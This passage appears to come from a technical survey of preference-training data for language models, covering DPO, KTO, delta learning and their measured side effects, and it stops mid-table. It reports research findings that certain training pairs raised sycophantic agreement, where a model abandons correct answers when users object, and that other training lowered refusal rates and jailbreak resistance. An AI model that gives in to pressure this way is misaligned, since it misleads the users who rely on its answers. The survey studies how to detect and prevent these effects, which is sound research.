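If the correct call becomes less likely because the model now prefers an equivalent call with its arguments in a different order, no harm is done. But the probability can also move to something worse. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed this with the simplest possible pairs, a single prompt with one-word answers:

| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Probability of the chosen word | Words that gained |
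|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

These are the largest drops during training, averaged over ten runs. Learning to prefer "No" to "Never" made the models more likely to answer "Yes".

A toy calculation shows how training a model with DPO to prefer "No" over "Never" can make "Yes" more likely. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and DPO shifts the model's internal state along the difference between the chosen and the rejected word. Suppose there are only two numbers, for how negative and how casual a word is, with "No" at (1, 1), "Never" at (2, 0) and "Yes" at (−1, 1). The difference between "No" and "Never" is (−1, 1). Its dot product with each word's numbers gives the change in that word's logit, which is 0 for "No", −2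 for "Never" and +2 for "Yes". If the probabilities were 85%, 10% and 5%, they become 69%, 1% and 30%. "Yes" gains because the subtraction cancels the negative meaning that "No" and "Never" share, leaving a shift towards less negative and more casual words.

The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to use DPO to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct refuse unsafe requests more often. In over 70% of the pairs, both answers were refusals. The refusal rate on the training prompts instead fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

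One might expect pairs with few edits to be the riskiest, but on two standard preference datasets the number of edits did not predict how far the chosen answer's probability would fall. A measure based on the model's internal states predicted it well. Add up the internal states over all tokens of each answer to get two vectors, C for the chosen answer and R for the rejected one. The similarity score is

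C · R − C · C

A higher score predicts a larger drop. If C is (3, 1), a rejected answer with R = (1, 3) scores 6 − 10 = −4. A near-copy with R = (3, 0.9) scores 9.9 − 10 = −0.1, and a longer near-copy with R = (4, 1.2) scores 13.2 − 10 = 3.2. By this measure, planting an extra argument is riskier than deleting one. Edit counts failed to predict the drop, but that doesn't show the tool calls are safe either, because standard datasets probably contain few near-copies.

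Razin and colleagues avoided the drop in refusals by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores. This raised refusal rates more than adding a loss term that trains the model to imitate the chosen answers.

Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, attribute the problem to the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The same DPO loss follows from a penalty that covers all possible answers and from one that covers only the answers in the data. They prove that under the narrower penalty, the best solution cuts the probability of both answers in a pair to at most 1/e, or about 37%, of their starting values if some answer outside the data has at least as high a reward. Their replacement loss strengthens the penalty on an answer as its probability falls. In their experiments, it reduced the problem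 and performed about as well as DPO.

### Separate weights for the two answers

Cui and colleagues switched to KTO, a method related to DPO that doesn't need paired answers. They argue that KTO raises the probability of the correct token if the chosen answer has a larger weight in the update than the rejected one.

That condition doesn't hold automatically. Let r be β times the logarithm of an answer's probability ratio, p/q. Ignoring a reference value that KTO subtracts from r, the answer's weight is σ(r)(1 − σ(r)), which is largest when r is zero. At the start, r is zero for both answers, so KTO pushes in the same direction as DPO unless someone has set a higher weight for good answers. The difference appears later. Suppose r has fallen to −0.1 for the chosen answer and −3 for the rejected one:

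| Method | Weight of the chosen answer | Weight of the rejected answer |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.052 | 0.052 |
| KTO | 0.249 | 0.045 |

KTO has almost stopped pushing the rejected answer down but still pushes the chosen one up. In DPO, both pushes fade together.

After KTO, the models filled in tool calls much more accurately. The scores below combine how many of the expected tools and arguments a model produced with how many of its own were correct, averaged over five test sets:

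| Model | Before training | After KTO |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 48.3 | 69.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 70.1 | 74.8 |

Part of the improvement came from the tool-specific checklists. On one test set, four small Qwen models averaged 50.5 without this training, 79.0 after training on errors from the general checklist alone, and 89.2 with the tool-specific checklists added.

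Cui and colleagues don't report scores for a model trained with DPO, so it is unclear how much the falling probabilities would have hurt performance. Reinforcement learning with a reward model failed badly on the same data. Qwen2.5-7B scored 4.4 on one test set after this training, compared with 59.2 after KTO. The reward model was accurate on held-out pairs, but it gave a high score to a malformed call followed by irrelevant code, much like the reward models that had learned to detect edited image descriptions.

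### The case for small differences

D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, argue that the two answers in a pair should differ as little as possible, so that training doesn't reinforce the wrong feature. In their method, CLAIR, the model to be trained writes an answer and a stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, revises it. The revision is the chosen answer and the original is the rejected one. CLAIR improves an answer instead of degrading it, so it has to assume that the revision is better, just as degradation assumes that the altered answer is worse.

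They also introduced APO-zero, a loss that treats the two answers separately:

loss = −σ(r(chosen)) + σ(r(rejected))

Its weights behave like those in the KTO example, so it can keep pushing the chosen answer up after the rejected one has fallen.

The comparison uses versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on several sets of pairs made from the same 32,000 prompts. The table gives the gain in points on two editions of MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each figure comes from the best of 18 checkpoints saved during training, which inflates the results for all the methods.

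| Chosen and rejected answer | DPO, June | APO-zero, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revision over the model's answer | +0.55 | +7.65 | +5.05 | +5.95 |
| Better over worse of the model's own answers | +4.00 | +4.65 | +5.20 | +5.35 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over the model's answer | −5.00 | −1.70 | −3.10 | −4.85 |

The last row supports the argument for small differences. GPT-4 Turbo also wrote the chosen answers there, but from scratch, and the trained model got worse. So the revising itself helped, not just the stronger writer.

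The choice of loss mattered as much as the choice of pairs. Training on the revisions with DPO barely helped on the June questions, but with APO-zero they were the best data in the study. On the August questions, the revisions did well with either loss, but their lead over the model's own answers was small.

The revisions were far from minimal, so these results don't show that tool-call pairs are harmless. The two answers shared 43% of their distinct tokens, compared with 39% for two separate answers from the same model, and turning one into the other took about 1,100 single-character edits. When an error is planted in a tool call, the two versions share nearly everything. The study is good evidence for removing irrelevant differences, but much weaker evidence for making the relevant one tiny. *DCRM* (2025) states the idea as a ratio, and hypothesises that a model learns more from a pair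 when the useful differences are a large share of all the differences.

CLAIR also improves the chosen answer, whereas planting an error leaves it unchanged. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give the example of a model whose answers usually score 9 out of 10. If the chosen answers score 8 and the rejected ones 6, every label is correct, but making the chosen answers more likely could still make the model worse.

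They found signs of this when weaker models had written most of the chosen answers. APO-zero then gained 0.80 points on the June questions, while a variant that lowers the probability of both answers, but lowers the rejected one's more, gained 2.70.

### Better chosen answers or worse rejected ones

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, varied the quality of the preferred and rejected answers separately. They collected five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on different combinations. Before DPO, the model had a length-corrected win rate of 12.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0.

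| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Best | Worst | 36.5% |
| Best | Low | 34.5% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% |
| Best | High | 33.6% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% |

Improving the chosen answer from low to best quality added 10.7 points, while worsening the rejected answer from high to worst quality added only 2.9. In a further test with identical chosen answers, widening the quality gap added 0.8 to 1.4 points.

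Their theory explains why. If the chosen and rejected answers are independent draws, the model that minimises the DPO loss gives each answer a probability proportional to

(share among chosen answers / share among rejected answers)^(1/β) × starting probability

Suppose there are only three kinds of answer and β is 1. The model starts with 20% excellent, 50% fair and 30% bad answers, and the chosen answers are 80% excellent, 19% fair and 1% bad. The table shows what happens with three sets of rejected answers:

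| Rejected answers (excellent, fair, bad) | Model after training (excellent, fair, bad) |
|---|---|
| 80%, 19%, 1% | 20%, 50%, 30% |
| 10%, 60%, 30% | 90%, 9%, 1% |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 83%, 16%, 0% |

In the first row, the rejected answers are as good as the chosen ones and the model learns nothing, so some contrast between them is essential. But in the last row, the rejected answers are worse than in the second row, and the trained model is slightly worse too. Fewer of the rejected answers are fair, so training does less to discourage fair answers, and the model rarely gave bad answers after training anyway.

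Pan and colleagues also compared DPO with plain imitation of the chosen answers. When the model being trained wrote the rejected answers, DPO reached 37.6% and imitation reached 35.8%. This fits the RISE results, where imitation produced most of the gain in mathematics.

The independence assumption fails for edited copies, and none of the rejected answers in these experiments was a damaged version of the chosen one. The results also don't show what happens when both answers are wrong. Still, they suggest fairly clearly that once the damage is large enough for the model to learn from, it is more useful to find better answers to damage than to add more damage.

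## A weaker model's answer as the rejected one

A smaller language model makes mistakes without the editor, list of errors and check on the edits that planting errors requires. In delta learning, a larger and a smaller model from the same family answer the same prompt, and the smaller model's answer becomes the rejected one. The "delta" is the difference in quality between the two answers. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) used such pairs to improve models that were already about as good as the larger model, or better. The developers of Olmo 3, an open family of language models, adopted the method within months. Studies from 2026 found that the pairs also pass on habits of the larger model that are unrelated to quality.

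### Three headings over two

The usual way to improve a model is to train it on better text than it can write itself. Geng and colleagues proposed that the difference between two worse texts can be enough. They first tested this on something easy to count, by treating the number of bold headings in an answer as its quality. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, wrote 5.9 headings on average when the prompt asked for bold sections. They trained copies of it on answers with fixed numbers of headings:

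| Training | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| Imitation | 9 headings | – | 24.6 |
| Imitation | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| Imitation | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered its average number of headings. Training it to prefer three headings to two raised the average to 81, although no answer in those pairs had more than three. The model had learned to turn nearly every word into a heading. The last two rows rule out the explanation that DPO adds headings no matter how the pairs are labeled.

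The result is also a warning that the labels, like those in a graded series, show which direction to move in but not how far. A reader would surely prefer six headings to 81, but nothing in the pairs indicates how many are too many.

The gains were much smaller when the paired answers differed in general quality instead of headings. Geng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with its own answers as the chosen ones and answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model as the rejected ones. DPO on these pairs raised its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 64.3. Starting from the same model, DPO with the labels swapped lowered the average to 63.2, and training it to imitate its own answers lowered it to 62.7. In another test, both answers came from older and weaker models. Training the model to imitate the better answers lowered its average to 56.1, while DPO on the same pairs raised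 it to 64.5.

### Matching a recipe that used GPT-4o

The larger test was against Tülu 3, an openly documented training recipe. Its preference data cover about 271,000 prompts. Strong models, some with 70 billion parameters or more, wrote the answers, and GPT-4o scored them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the starting model, which had 8 billion parameters, but replaced every answer. In their best version, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the chosen answers and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected ones, with no judge to pay. These are averages over eleven benchmarks:

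| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen answers | Average of the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 data | several models | 63.0 |

A large part of these gains comes from AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark that uses an LLM judge, where the best small pair raised the score from 12.2 to 36.1. The small models' pairs still match the Tülu 3 data without it. Over the other ten benchmarks, they added 4.4 points and the Tülu 3 data added 4.3. The method also matched the original preference data for OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model in the Olmo family, with averages of 55.0 and 54.8.

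Labeling pairs by model size makes some labels wrong, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. GPT-4o's labels matched the size-based ones on 80.5% of the pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average score of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from the size-based labels.

Geng and colleagues read some of the pairs and found that the difference between the two models' answers varied from pair to pair. Sometimes only the 3B model's answer was correct. On factual questions it sometimes gave more detail, and on questions with short answers it sometimes included reasoning where the 1.5B model gave only a result.

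They then tried all 21 pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o rated the answers from 1 to 5, and the trained model's average rose with the gap in ratings until the gap reached about 0.55. Larger gaps brought no further gain. Improving the chosen answers also helped, but only until the model that wrote them was about as good as the model being trained.

This seems to conflict with the finding by Pan, Cai and colleagues that the quality of the chosen answer matters most. The difference in tests may partly explain the conflict. Pan, Cai and colleagues used only AlpacaEval, where style counts for a lot, while Geng and colleagues averaged over tests of knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and code. In both studies, though, making the rejected answer worse and worse soon stopped helping.

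Two of the 21 combinations made the model worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen answers, and a 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. The probability of both the chosen and rejected answers fell during training, as it did with near-identical tool calls. Geng and colleagues suspect that this drop does more harm when both answers are much better than anything the model in training would write, because DPO then makes good behaviour less likely.

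### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning works in a much simpler setting, logistic regression. A classifier sorts points into two classes with a flat boundary, and an arrow at right angles to the boundary describes it completely. If the points are spread evenly in all directions, the classifier's accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the correct one:

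accuracy = 1 − angle/180°

Two teachers label each point, and training makes the student more likely to give the better teacher's label and less likely to give the worse teacher's. Where the teachers agree, the two pushes cancel. On average, the student's arrow moves in the direction

better teacher's arrow − worse teacher's arrow

with both arrows scaled to length one. Suppose the correct arrow is (1, 0, 0, 0), so the other three numbers represent different kinds of error:

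| Classifier | Arrow | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Student | (0.8, 0.6, 0, 0) | 79.5% |
| Better teacher | (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0) | 70.5% |
| Worse teacher | (0, 0, 0, 1) | 50.0% |
| Student plus 0.1 × the difference | (0.86, 0.6, 0.08, −0.1) | 80.3% |
| Student plus 1 × the difference | (1.4, 0.6, 0.8, −1) | 74.8% |

The student improves even though both teachers are worse than it is, whereas imitating the better teacher would eventually pull it down to 70.5%. But the difference between the teachers also contains their errors, so training for too long harms the student.

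The first small step helps if

(a₁ − a₂)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ × overlap

Here a₀, a₁ and a₂ are the first numbers in the arrows of the student, the better teacher and the worse teacher. The overlap measures how much the difference between the teachers points towards the student's errors. In the example, the overlap is zero and the left side is 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216, so the step helps.

With many dimensions, randomly drawn errors almost never point the same way, so the overlap is usually tiny. Geng and colleagues calculate that if a student is 80% accurate and its two teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, at least 90% of teacher pairs help when there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

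The argument's weakest assumption is that the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's. Language models learn from similar text and probably share many faults. Suppose the better teacher makes the same kind of error as the student, so that its arrow is (0.6, 0.8, 0, 0). The teacher is still 70.5% accurate, but the same small step now lowers the student's accuracy from 79.5% to 78.5%. The step strengthens a fault that the student shares with the better teacher but not with the worse one.

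### Use in Olmo 3

The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) describes delta pairs for a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen reasoning and answer for each of 200,000 prompts, and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The previous recipe needed responses from a varied pool of models for a judge to compare, but few open models at the time showed their reasoning.

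The team filtered the chosen answers by topic and removed those that revealed which model had written them. They did not filter the rejected answers, because mistakes in those might provide a useful contrast. To save compute, they tested mixtures of prompts on models that answer without long reasoning, then generated reasoning for only the three best mixtures. They also found it important to stop training early. This is consistent with the logistic-regression example, but early stopping is common with DPO in general.

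The team trained the version of Olmo 3 that answers directly on a combination of delta pairs and pairs ranked by an LLM judge. *Olmo 3* reports that the two kinds of data produced complementary gains.

### When both answers are wrong

For a mathematics problem, the obvious difference between a good and a bad answer is whether the result is correct. Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, tested how much this matters. They had Nemotron-4B, a small reasoning model, write solutions to 3,500 problems, then made four sets of pairs, one for each combination of correct and incorrect results. They used DPO to train the larger Nemotron-8B on each set. Before training, Nemotron-8B scored about 71.1% on mathematics.

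| Chosen | Rejected | Mathematics | Science and engineering |
|---|---|---|---|
| correct | incorrect | 73.0% | 57.26% |
| correct | correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.72% |
| incorrect | incorrect | 71.9% | 57.09% |
| incorrect | correct | between 71.9% and 73.0% | 56.63% |

All four sets improved the model's performance in mathematics, even the one that marked wrong solutions as better than right ones. Lee and colleagues conclude that the model learns only partly from correct results, and that much of the rest comes from the quality of the reasoning.

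The experiment supports the first claim better than the second. The same model wrote both solutions, so unless something else ranked two wrong solutions, the chosen one was no better than the rejected one on average. The model still improved, and it also improved when the labels were reversed. Some of the gain therefore probably comes from DPO training on such solutions regardless of the labels, for instance because it changes how long the model reasons. Delta learning doesn't predict this result, since pairs without a difference had almost no effect in the heading test. Training on randomly labelled pairs would show how much of the gain depends on the labels.

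On science and engineering questions, models trained on pairs with an incorrect rejected solution scored about half a point higher than models trained on pairs with a correct rejected solution. Lee and colleagues suggest that learning to avoid flawed reasoning may carry over to new subjects better than learning to copy correct solutions, but the difference is small.

The paper's other experiments support delta learning more directly. A 7B model from the s1 family of reasoning models wrote the chosen solutions, and a 3B model from the same family wrote the rejected ones. Nobody checked whether the solutions were correct. DPO on these pairs helped about as much as DPO on correct and incorrect solutions from DeepSeek-R1, a far stronger model. Training Nemotron-8B to imitate the 7B model's solutions made it worse.

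They then kept the 3B model's solutions as the rejected ones and used stronger and stronger models for the chosen ones. Scores on mathematics hardly changed, but scores on science and code rose steadily. An LLM judge rated five aspects of the reasoning from 1 to 5. The gap between chosen and rejected solutions in step coherence (whether each step follows from the last) grew from 0.96 when the 7B model produced the chosen solutions to 2.08 when a 49B model did. Lee and colleagues credit the wider gap for the gains outside mathematics. But the chosen solutions also got better as the gap grew, so either change could be responsible.

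They also used the judge's ratings to choose pairs. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest rating gap in one aspect worked about as well as training on all 16,500, and step coherence was the most reliable aspect to select by. On hard mathematics problems, the full set gave 60%, and each set of 5,000 came within 0.65 points of that. Without a comparison to 5,000 random pairs, it is unclear how much the selection contributed.

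### Two writers, two styles

Every language model has habits of style. If one model writes all the chosen answers and another writes all the rejected ones, any difference in their habits predicts the label. The shortcut that Curci and colleagues derived for surface-feature accuracy measures how strongly, and its proof is short. Suppose the writer of the chosen answers uses some feature, such as a bulleted list, at rate a, and the writer of the rejected answers uses it at rate b. If the two write independently, the possible outcomes for a pair are:

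- Only the chosen answer has a list, with probability a(1 − b).
- Both or neither have one, with probability ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). These are ties.
- Only the rejected answer has a list, with probability (1 − a)b.

Surface-feature accuracy counts the first outcome in full and the ties as half:

a(1 − b) + ½[ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)] = a − ab + ½[1 − a − b + 2ab] = ½ + ½(a − b)

The result doesn't depend on the number of pairs, so collecting more data from the same two models doesn't change the artefact's strength.

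Adding more models can make their habits less useful for predicting which answer was chosen. The formula still holds for a pool of models, but with the average gap over all pairs. Suppose one model uses lists in 80% of answers and another in 20%. If the first always writes the chosen answer, guessing the chosen answer from list use has an accuracy of 0.80. If the first writes the chosen answer in 60% of the pairs and the rejected one in 40%, the average gap is 0.6 × 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.12, and the accuracy drops to 0.56. Pooling can't remove a habit that better models generally share, such as writing longer answers.

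Curci and colleagues then measured length in five datasets with two writers each, and in the dataset they based their experiments on, where many models wrote the answers and an LLM judge ranked them.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen answer longer |
|---|---|
| Many models, ranked by a judge | 55% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | 82% |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 81% |
| Gemma 2 27B over 9B | 87% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 1B | 48% |
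| OLMo 2 32B over 1B | 44% |

Length is a strong clue for the Qwen and Gemma pairs but almost useless for the OLMo pairs, so they also tested formatting. They gave a simple classifier eleven features of answers to school mathematics problems, such as bold text, numbered lists and the mark before the final result, but not the words or the length. For an OLMo pair with little difference in length, it scored a randomly drawn chosen answer above a randomly drawn rejected one 83% of the time. For another pair, which they picked as an extreme case, it did so every time.

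### How much the single pairs cost in performance

Curci and colleagues measured the effect on training by keeping the judged dataset's prompts and replacing its answers. The table shows the change in average benchmark score after DPO. The second column averages the results from five datasets, each with answers from a single pair of writers. The third pools answers from mostly the same writers, and the fourth uses nine different models, sorted into three tiers by their benchmark scores.

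| Model in training | Judged data | Single pairs | Same writers pooled | Nine writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B, before preference training | +4.80 | −0.14 | not run | not run |
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 |

The judged data gave better results in every row. Models trained on single pairs ranked their training pairs about 27 percentage points more accurately than models trained on the judged data, but they improved less on the benchmarks. One would expect this if they were learning to tell two writers apart.

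Data from nine writers worked better than data from a single pair for three of the four models that Curci and colleagues tested. Most of the gain came from IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. On Qwen1.5 4B, for example, the IFEval score rose by 9.1 points with nine writers but did not change on average with single pairs. The new writers also differed from the old ones in quality, so the third column, which mostly mixes the same writers, is a cleaner test of variety. There, the advantage over single pairs was at most 0.4 points. Variety seems to help, but it gives only a small part of the gain from the judged data.

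The link to style is also indirect. Curci and colleagues did not retrain with the formatting differences removed, because the relevant features vary by type of prompt. Part of the gap may arise because the judge ranks the actual answers, while sorting by model size ranks only the models that produced them.

### Why the two results conflict

Geng and colleagues found that two small models could match a judged dataset, and Curci and colleagues found that several such pairs fell far short of one. The datasets were similar and both teams used a form of DPO that corrects for length. Several differences could explain the conflict, though none does so completely:

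- **The writers.** Curci and colleagues did not use Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B, the best pair from 2025. Some of their writers were much stronger than the models in training. Gemma 2 27B over 9B, for instance, resembles the 72B-over-32B combination that did harm in the earlier study.
- **Length.** In the best pair from 2025, the chosen answers were shorter on average, at 709 tokens against 777. Geng and colleagues suspect that the small models sometimes repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Curci and colleagues discarded answers that ran into the limit. But their OLMo pairs had almost no length bias and still did badly.
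- **The model in training.** Geng and colleagues started from 7B and 8B models that had not yet had preference training. Most of Curci and colleagues' models were smaller, and nearly all were finished chat models. OLMo 2 1B was not a finished chat model, however, and single pairs didn't help it either.
- **The size of the updates.** Curci and colleagues found that a learning rate of one in a million often badly damaged models trained on single pairs, so they also tried rates up to a hundred times lower. At very low rates a model hardly changes, which may be why so many of their averages are close to zero.

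The most likely causes seem to be the choice of models that wrote the answers and the size of the model being trained. The most useful missing experiment would be to train OLMo 2 1B on answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. If the 1B model improved as much as it did with judged data, the cause would be the choice of models that wrote the answers. If it didn't, the cause would more likely be the small size of the model being trained.

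### Giving in to the user

Single pairs can also teach behaviour that never appears in the answers. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) studied sycophantic agreement, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects. They took 1,000 multiple-choice questions that all their models answered correctly and followed each answer with one of eleven objections, such as "Are you sure?" or "I think you are wrong. Correct yourself." The sycophancy rate is the share of cases in which the model then switched to a wrong answer.

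For the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model that answers directly, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO, and was 33% after the later reinforcement learning. The DPO data contained 125,000 delta pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, 125,000 pairs ranked by a GPT model from the answers of 23 models, and 10,000 longer conversations. Blank and colleagues also trained on the two sets of pairs separately. The GPT-ranked pairs led to a rate of 21%. The delta pairs led to 35% according to their main text and 38% in their detailed results.

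They checked this on the Tülu 3 model, whose official judged data had lowered the rate from 11% to 7%. When they replaced the answers in that data with delta pairs from the two Qwen3 models, DPO raised the rate to 27%.

The pairs look harmless, and a reader would expect training on them to reduce sycophancy. Only 4% of the examples have more than one user message. The user corrects a fact in only 11 examples, and the model doesn't wrongly give in to any of those corrections. An LLM judge found that 5.9% of the chosen answers and 6.4% of the rejected ones agreed with a user's opinion. When only one answer in a pair accepted a false claim, it was the rejected one 89% of the time.

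### Predicting the rate from the two writers

Blank and colleagues traced the effect to the models that wrote the answers. On the same test, Qwen3 32B gave in 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B only 0.6%. They predict the trained model's rate from

ln(chosen writer's rate / rejected writer's rate)

which is about 3.1 for this pair. The formula comes from the reward implicit in DPO. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the logarithm of how much more likely the first model is to write an answer than the second. Blank and colleagues use the ratio of sycophancy rates as a rough stand-in for that quantity. Over 15 pairs of writers from three model families, it explained 76% of the variation in the trained models' rates.

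The clearest test is to swap the chosen and rejected labels without changing the text. Six pairs of writers allow this comparison. Before DPO, the rate was 12.5%.

| Chosen over rejected | Log-ratio | Rate after DPO | Rate with labels swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | +3.1 | 38.1% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3 4B over 0.6B | +2.4 | 28.0% | 0.5% |
| Qwen3 14B over 0.6B | +2.2 | 36.5% | 0.2% |
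| Llama 3.1 8B over 3.2 1B | +0.6 | 22.2% | 5.1% |
| OLMo 2 7B over 32B | +0.5 | 17.9% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3 4B over 14B | +0.2 | 6.6% | 24.5% |

The first five rows fit the prediction. The OLMo pair is the most convincing because its smaller model is the more sycophantic one, so the effect can't simply come from preferring the larger model's answers. The last row contradicts the prediction. Qwen3 4B gives in slightly more often than 14B (6.7% against 5.3%), yet preferring its answers made the trained model less sycophantic. That gap is small, so some other difference between the two models may have mattered more.

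The 0.6% figure overstates how well swapping the labels fixed the problem. The swap trains the model to write like Qwen3 0.6B, and its accuracy on the full set of questions fell from 56% to 39%. More than half of that drop may be due to format, because the test allowed only a short reply and the model often reached the limit before naming an option. When the user named a particular wrong answer, the model still gave in 82% of the time.

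When an objection suggested another answer, Olmo 3 already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, and 96.7% afterwards. The rise from 12% to 32% therefore applies only to objections that don't suggest one.

Blank and colleagues also found this effect with six methods related to DPO, including KTO and APO-zero, with rates ranging from 32% to 45%. Training the model to imitate the chosen answers raised the rate to only 21%, so most of the increase comes from the contrast between the two writers.

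Geng and colleagues had seen something similar with jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safety training. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than 1.5B, with a resistance score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. After training on pairs in which the 3B model's answer was the preferred one, the Tülu model's resistance fell from 90.1 to 74.7. The original Tülu 3 data also lowered it, to 79.1, so the choice of which models wrote the answers explains only part of the drop.

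### Why filtering failed

If a few bad examples had caused the sycophancy, removing them would have reduced it. Blank and colleagues first searched for such examples using the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. They measured how DPO had changed these activations on the sycophancy test, then looked for training pairs whose chosen and rejected answers differed in the same direction. Earlier researchers had used this method to remove 30,000 pairs, which reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%. Here, removing 60,000 pairs did not reduce sycophancy.

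They also tried the reverse, selecting the 25,000 delta pairs that should encourage sycophancy most. They scored each pair by instructing a model to yield to social pressure and measuring how much this raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. With the normal Olmo 3 training settings, these pairs made a model no more sycophantic than 25,000 random pairs did. The same selection method worked on an older dataset with more varied sources.

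The effect of dataset size helps explain both failures. Blank and colleagues trained on random samples of the delta pairs:

| Delta pairs | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12.5% |
| 10,000 | 14.3% |
| 20,000 | 17.9% |
| 50,000 | 27.3% |
| 75,000 | 31.1% |
| 100,000 | 33.0% |

Each pair seems to contribute a little, and no group contributes much more than the others. Even if all 60,000 removed pairs had been delta pairs, 65,000 would have remained, and a random sample of that size would still raise the rate to almost 30%. It is unknown what in the text carries the signal.

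Since filtering doesn't work, the problem has to be addressed before the pairs are written. Blank and colleagues recommend using models with similar sycophancy rates to write the answers, and suggest a judged pool of models as a practical way to do this. Training on the judged half of the Olmo 3 data still raised the sycophancy rate from 12% to 21%, perhaps because stronger models tend to be more sycophantic and also win more comparisons. Testing the models first is more direct, but it works only for faults someone thinks to test for.

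## Degraded tutoring replies beside human judgements, and the labour saved

A tutor who responds to a wrong calculation has to find the mistake and offer a useful hint without giving away the answer. In *Towards Reward Modeling for AI Tutors in Math Mistake Remediation*, Petukhova and Kochmar (2026) trained reward models to score such replies. They compared training pairs derived from human ratings with synthetic pairs, which a language model made by improving or degrading replies. Models trained on either kind matched human preferences about equally often.

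### From ratings to pairs

The replies come from MRBench, a collection of 192 tutoring conversations in which a student has made a mathematical mistake. Each conversation has eight or nine possible next replies, written by human tutors or one of seven language models, 1,596 in total. People had rated each reply on eight aspects, such as whether it locates the mistake and makes the next step clear.

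These ratings don't directly show which of two replies is better overall. An earlier project gave all eight aspects equal weight and added them up, which produced many ties. Petukhova and Kochmar instead chose weights after reading through the conversations:

| Aspect | Weight |
|---|---|
| Locating the mistake, giving guidance, coherence | 1 each |
| Identifying that there is a mistake, clear next step | 0.5 each |
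| Withholding the answer, sounding human | 0.25 each |
| Encouraging tone | 0.05 |

A full rating counts for the whole weight and a partial one for half, so a perfect reply scores 4.55. The researchers ranked the replies to each conversation by score, which gave 2,979 training pairs, and set aside other conversations for testing. The pairs only partly reflect human judgement, because people supplied the ratings but the researchers guessed the weights.

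To test the guess, four people with master's degrees in computer science or language technology compared replies directly. When the scores of two replies differed by more than 0.5, all four always agreed with each other, and they agreed with the scores 88% of the time. On closer pairs, the annotators' agreement fell to a kappa of 0.62.

In one conversation, the student says that 6 times 9 + 2 is 99. The reply with a perfect score explains that multiplication comes before addition. The annotators preferred "Great try! What was your first step?" because it lets the student find the error. That reply scores only 3.30 because it doesn't locate the mistake.

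After discussing their choices, the annotators agreed on six priorities, from most to least important: being factually correct, identifying and locating the mistake, guiding the student step by step, targeting the actual misunderstanding, withholding the final answer, and being clear.

### Making replies better and worse

Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, wrote the synthetic replies. If a reply already had top ratings for guidance, a clear next step, coherence and withholding the answer, Claude degraded it in one aspect at a time. Here is an invented example for a student who says that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5:

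| Version | Reply |
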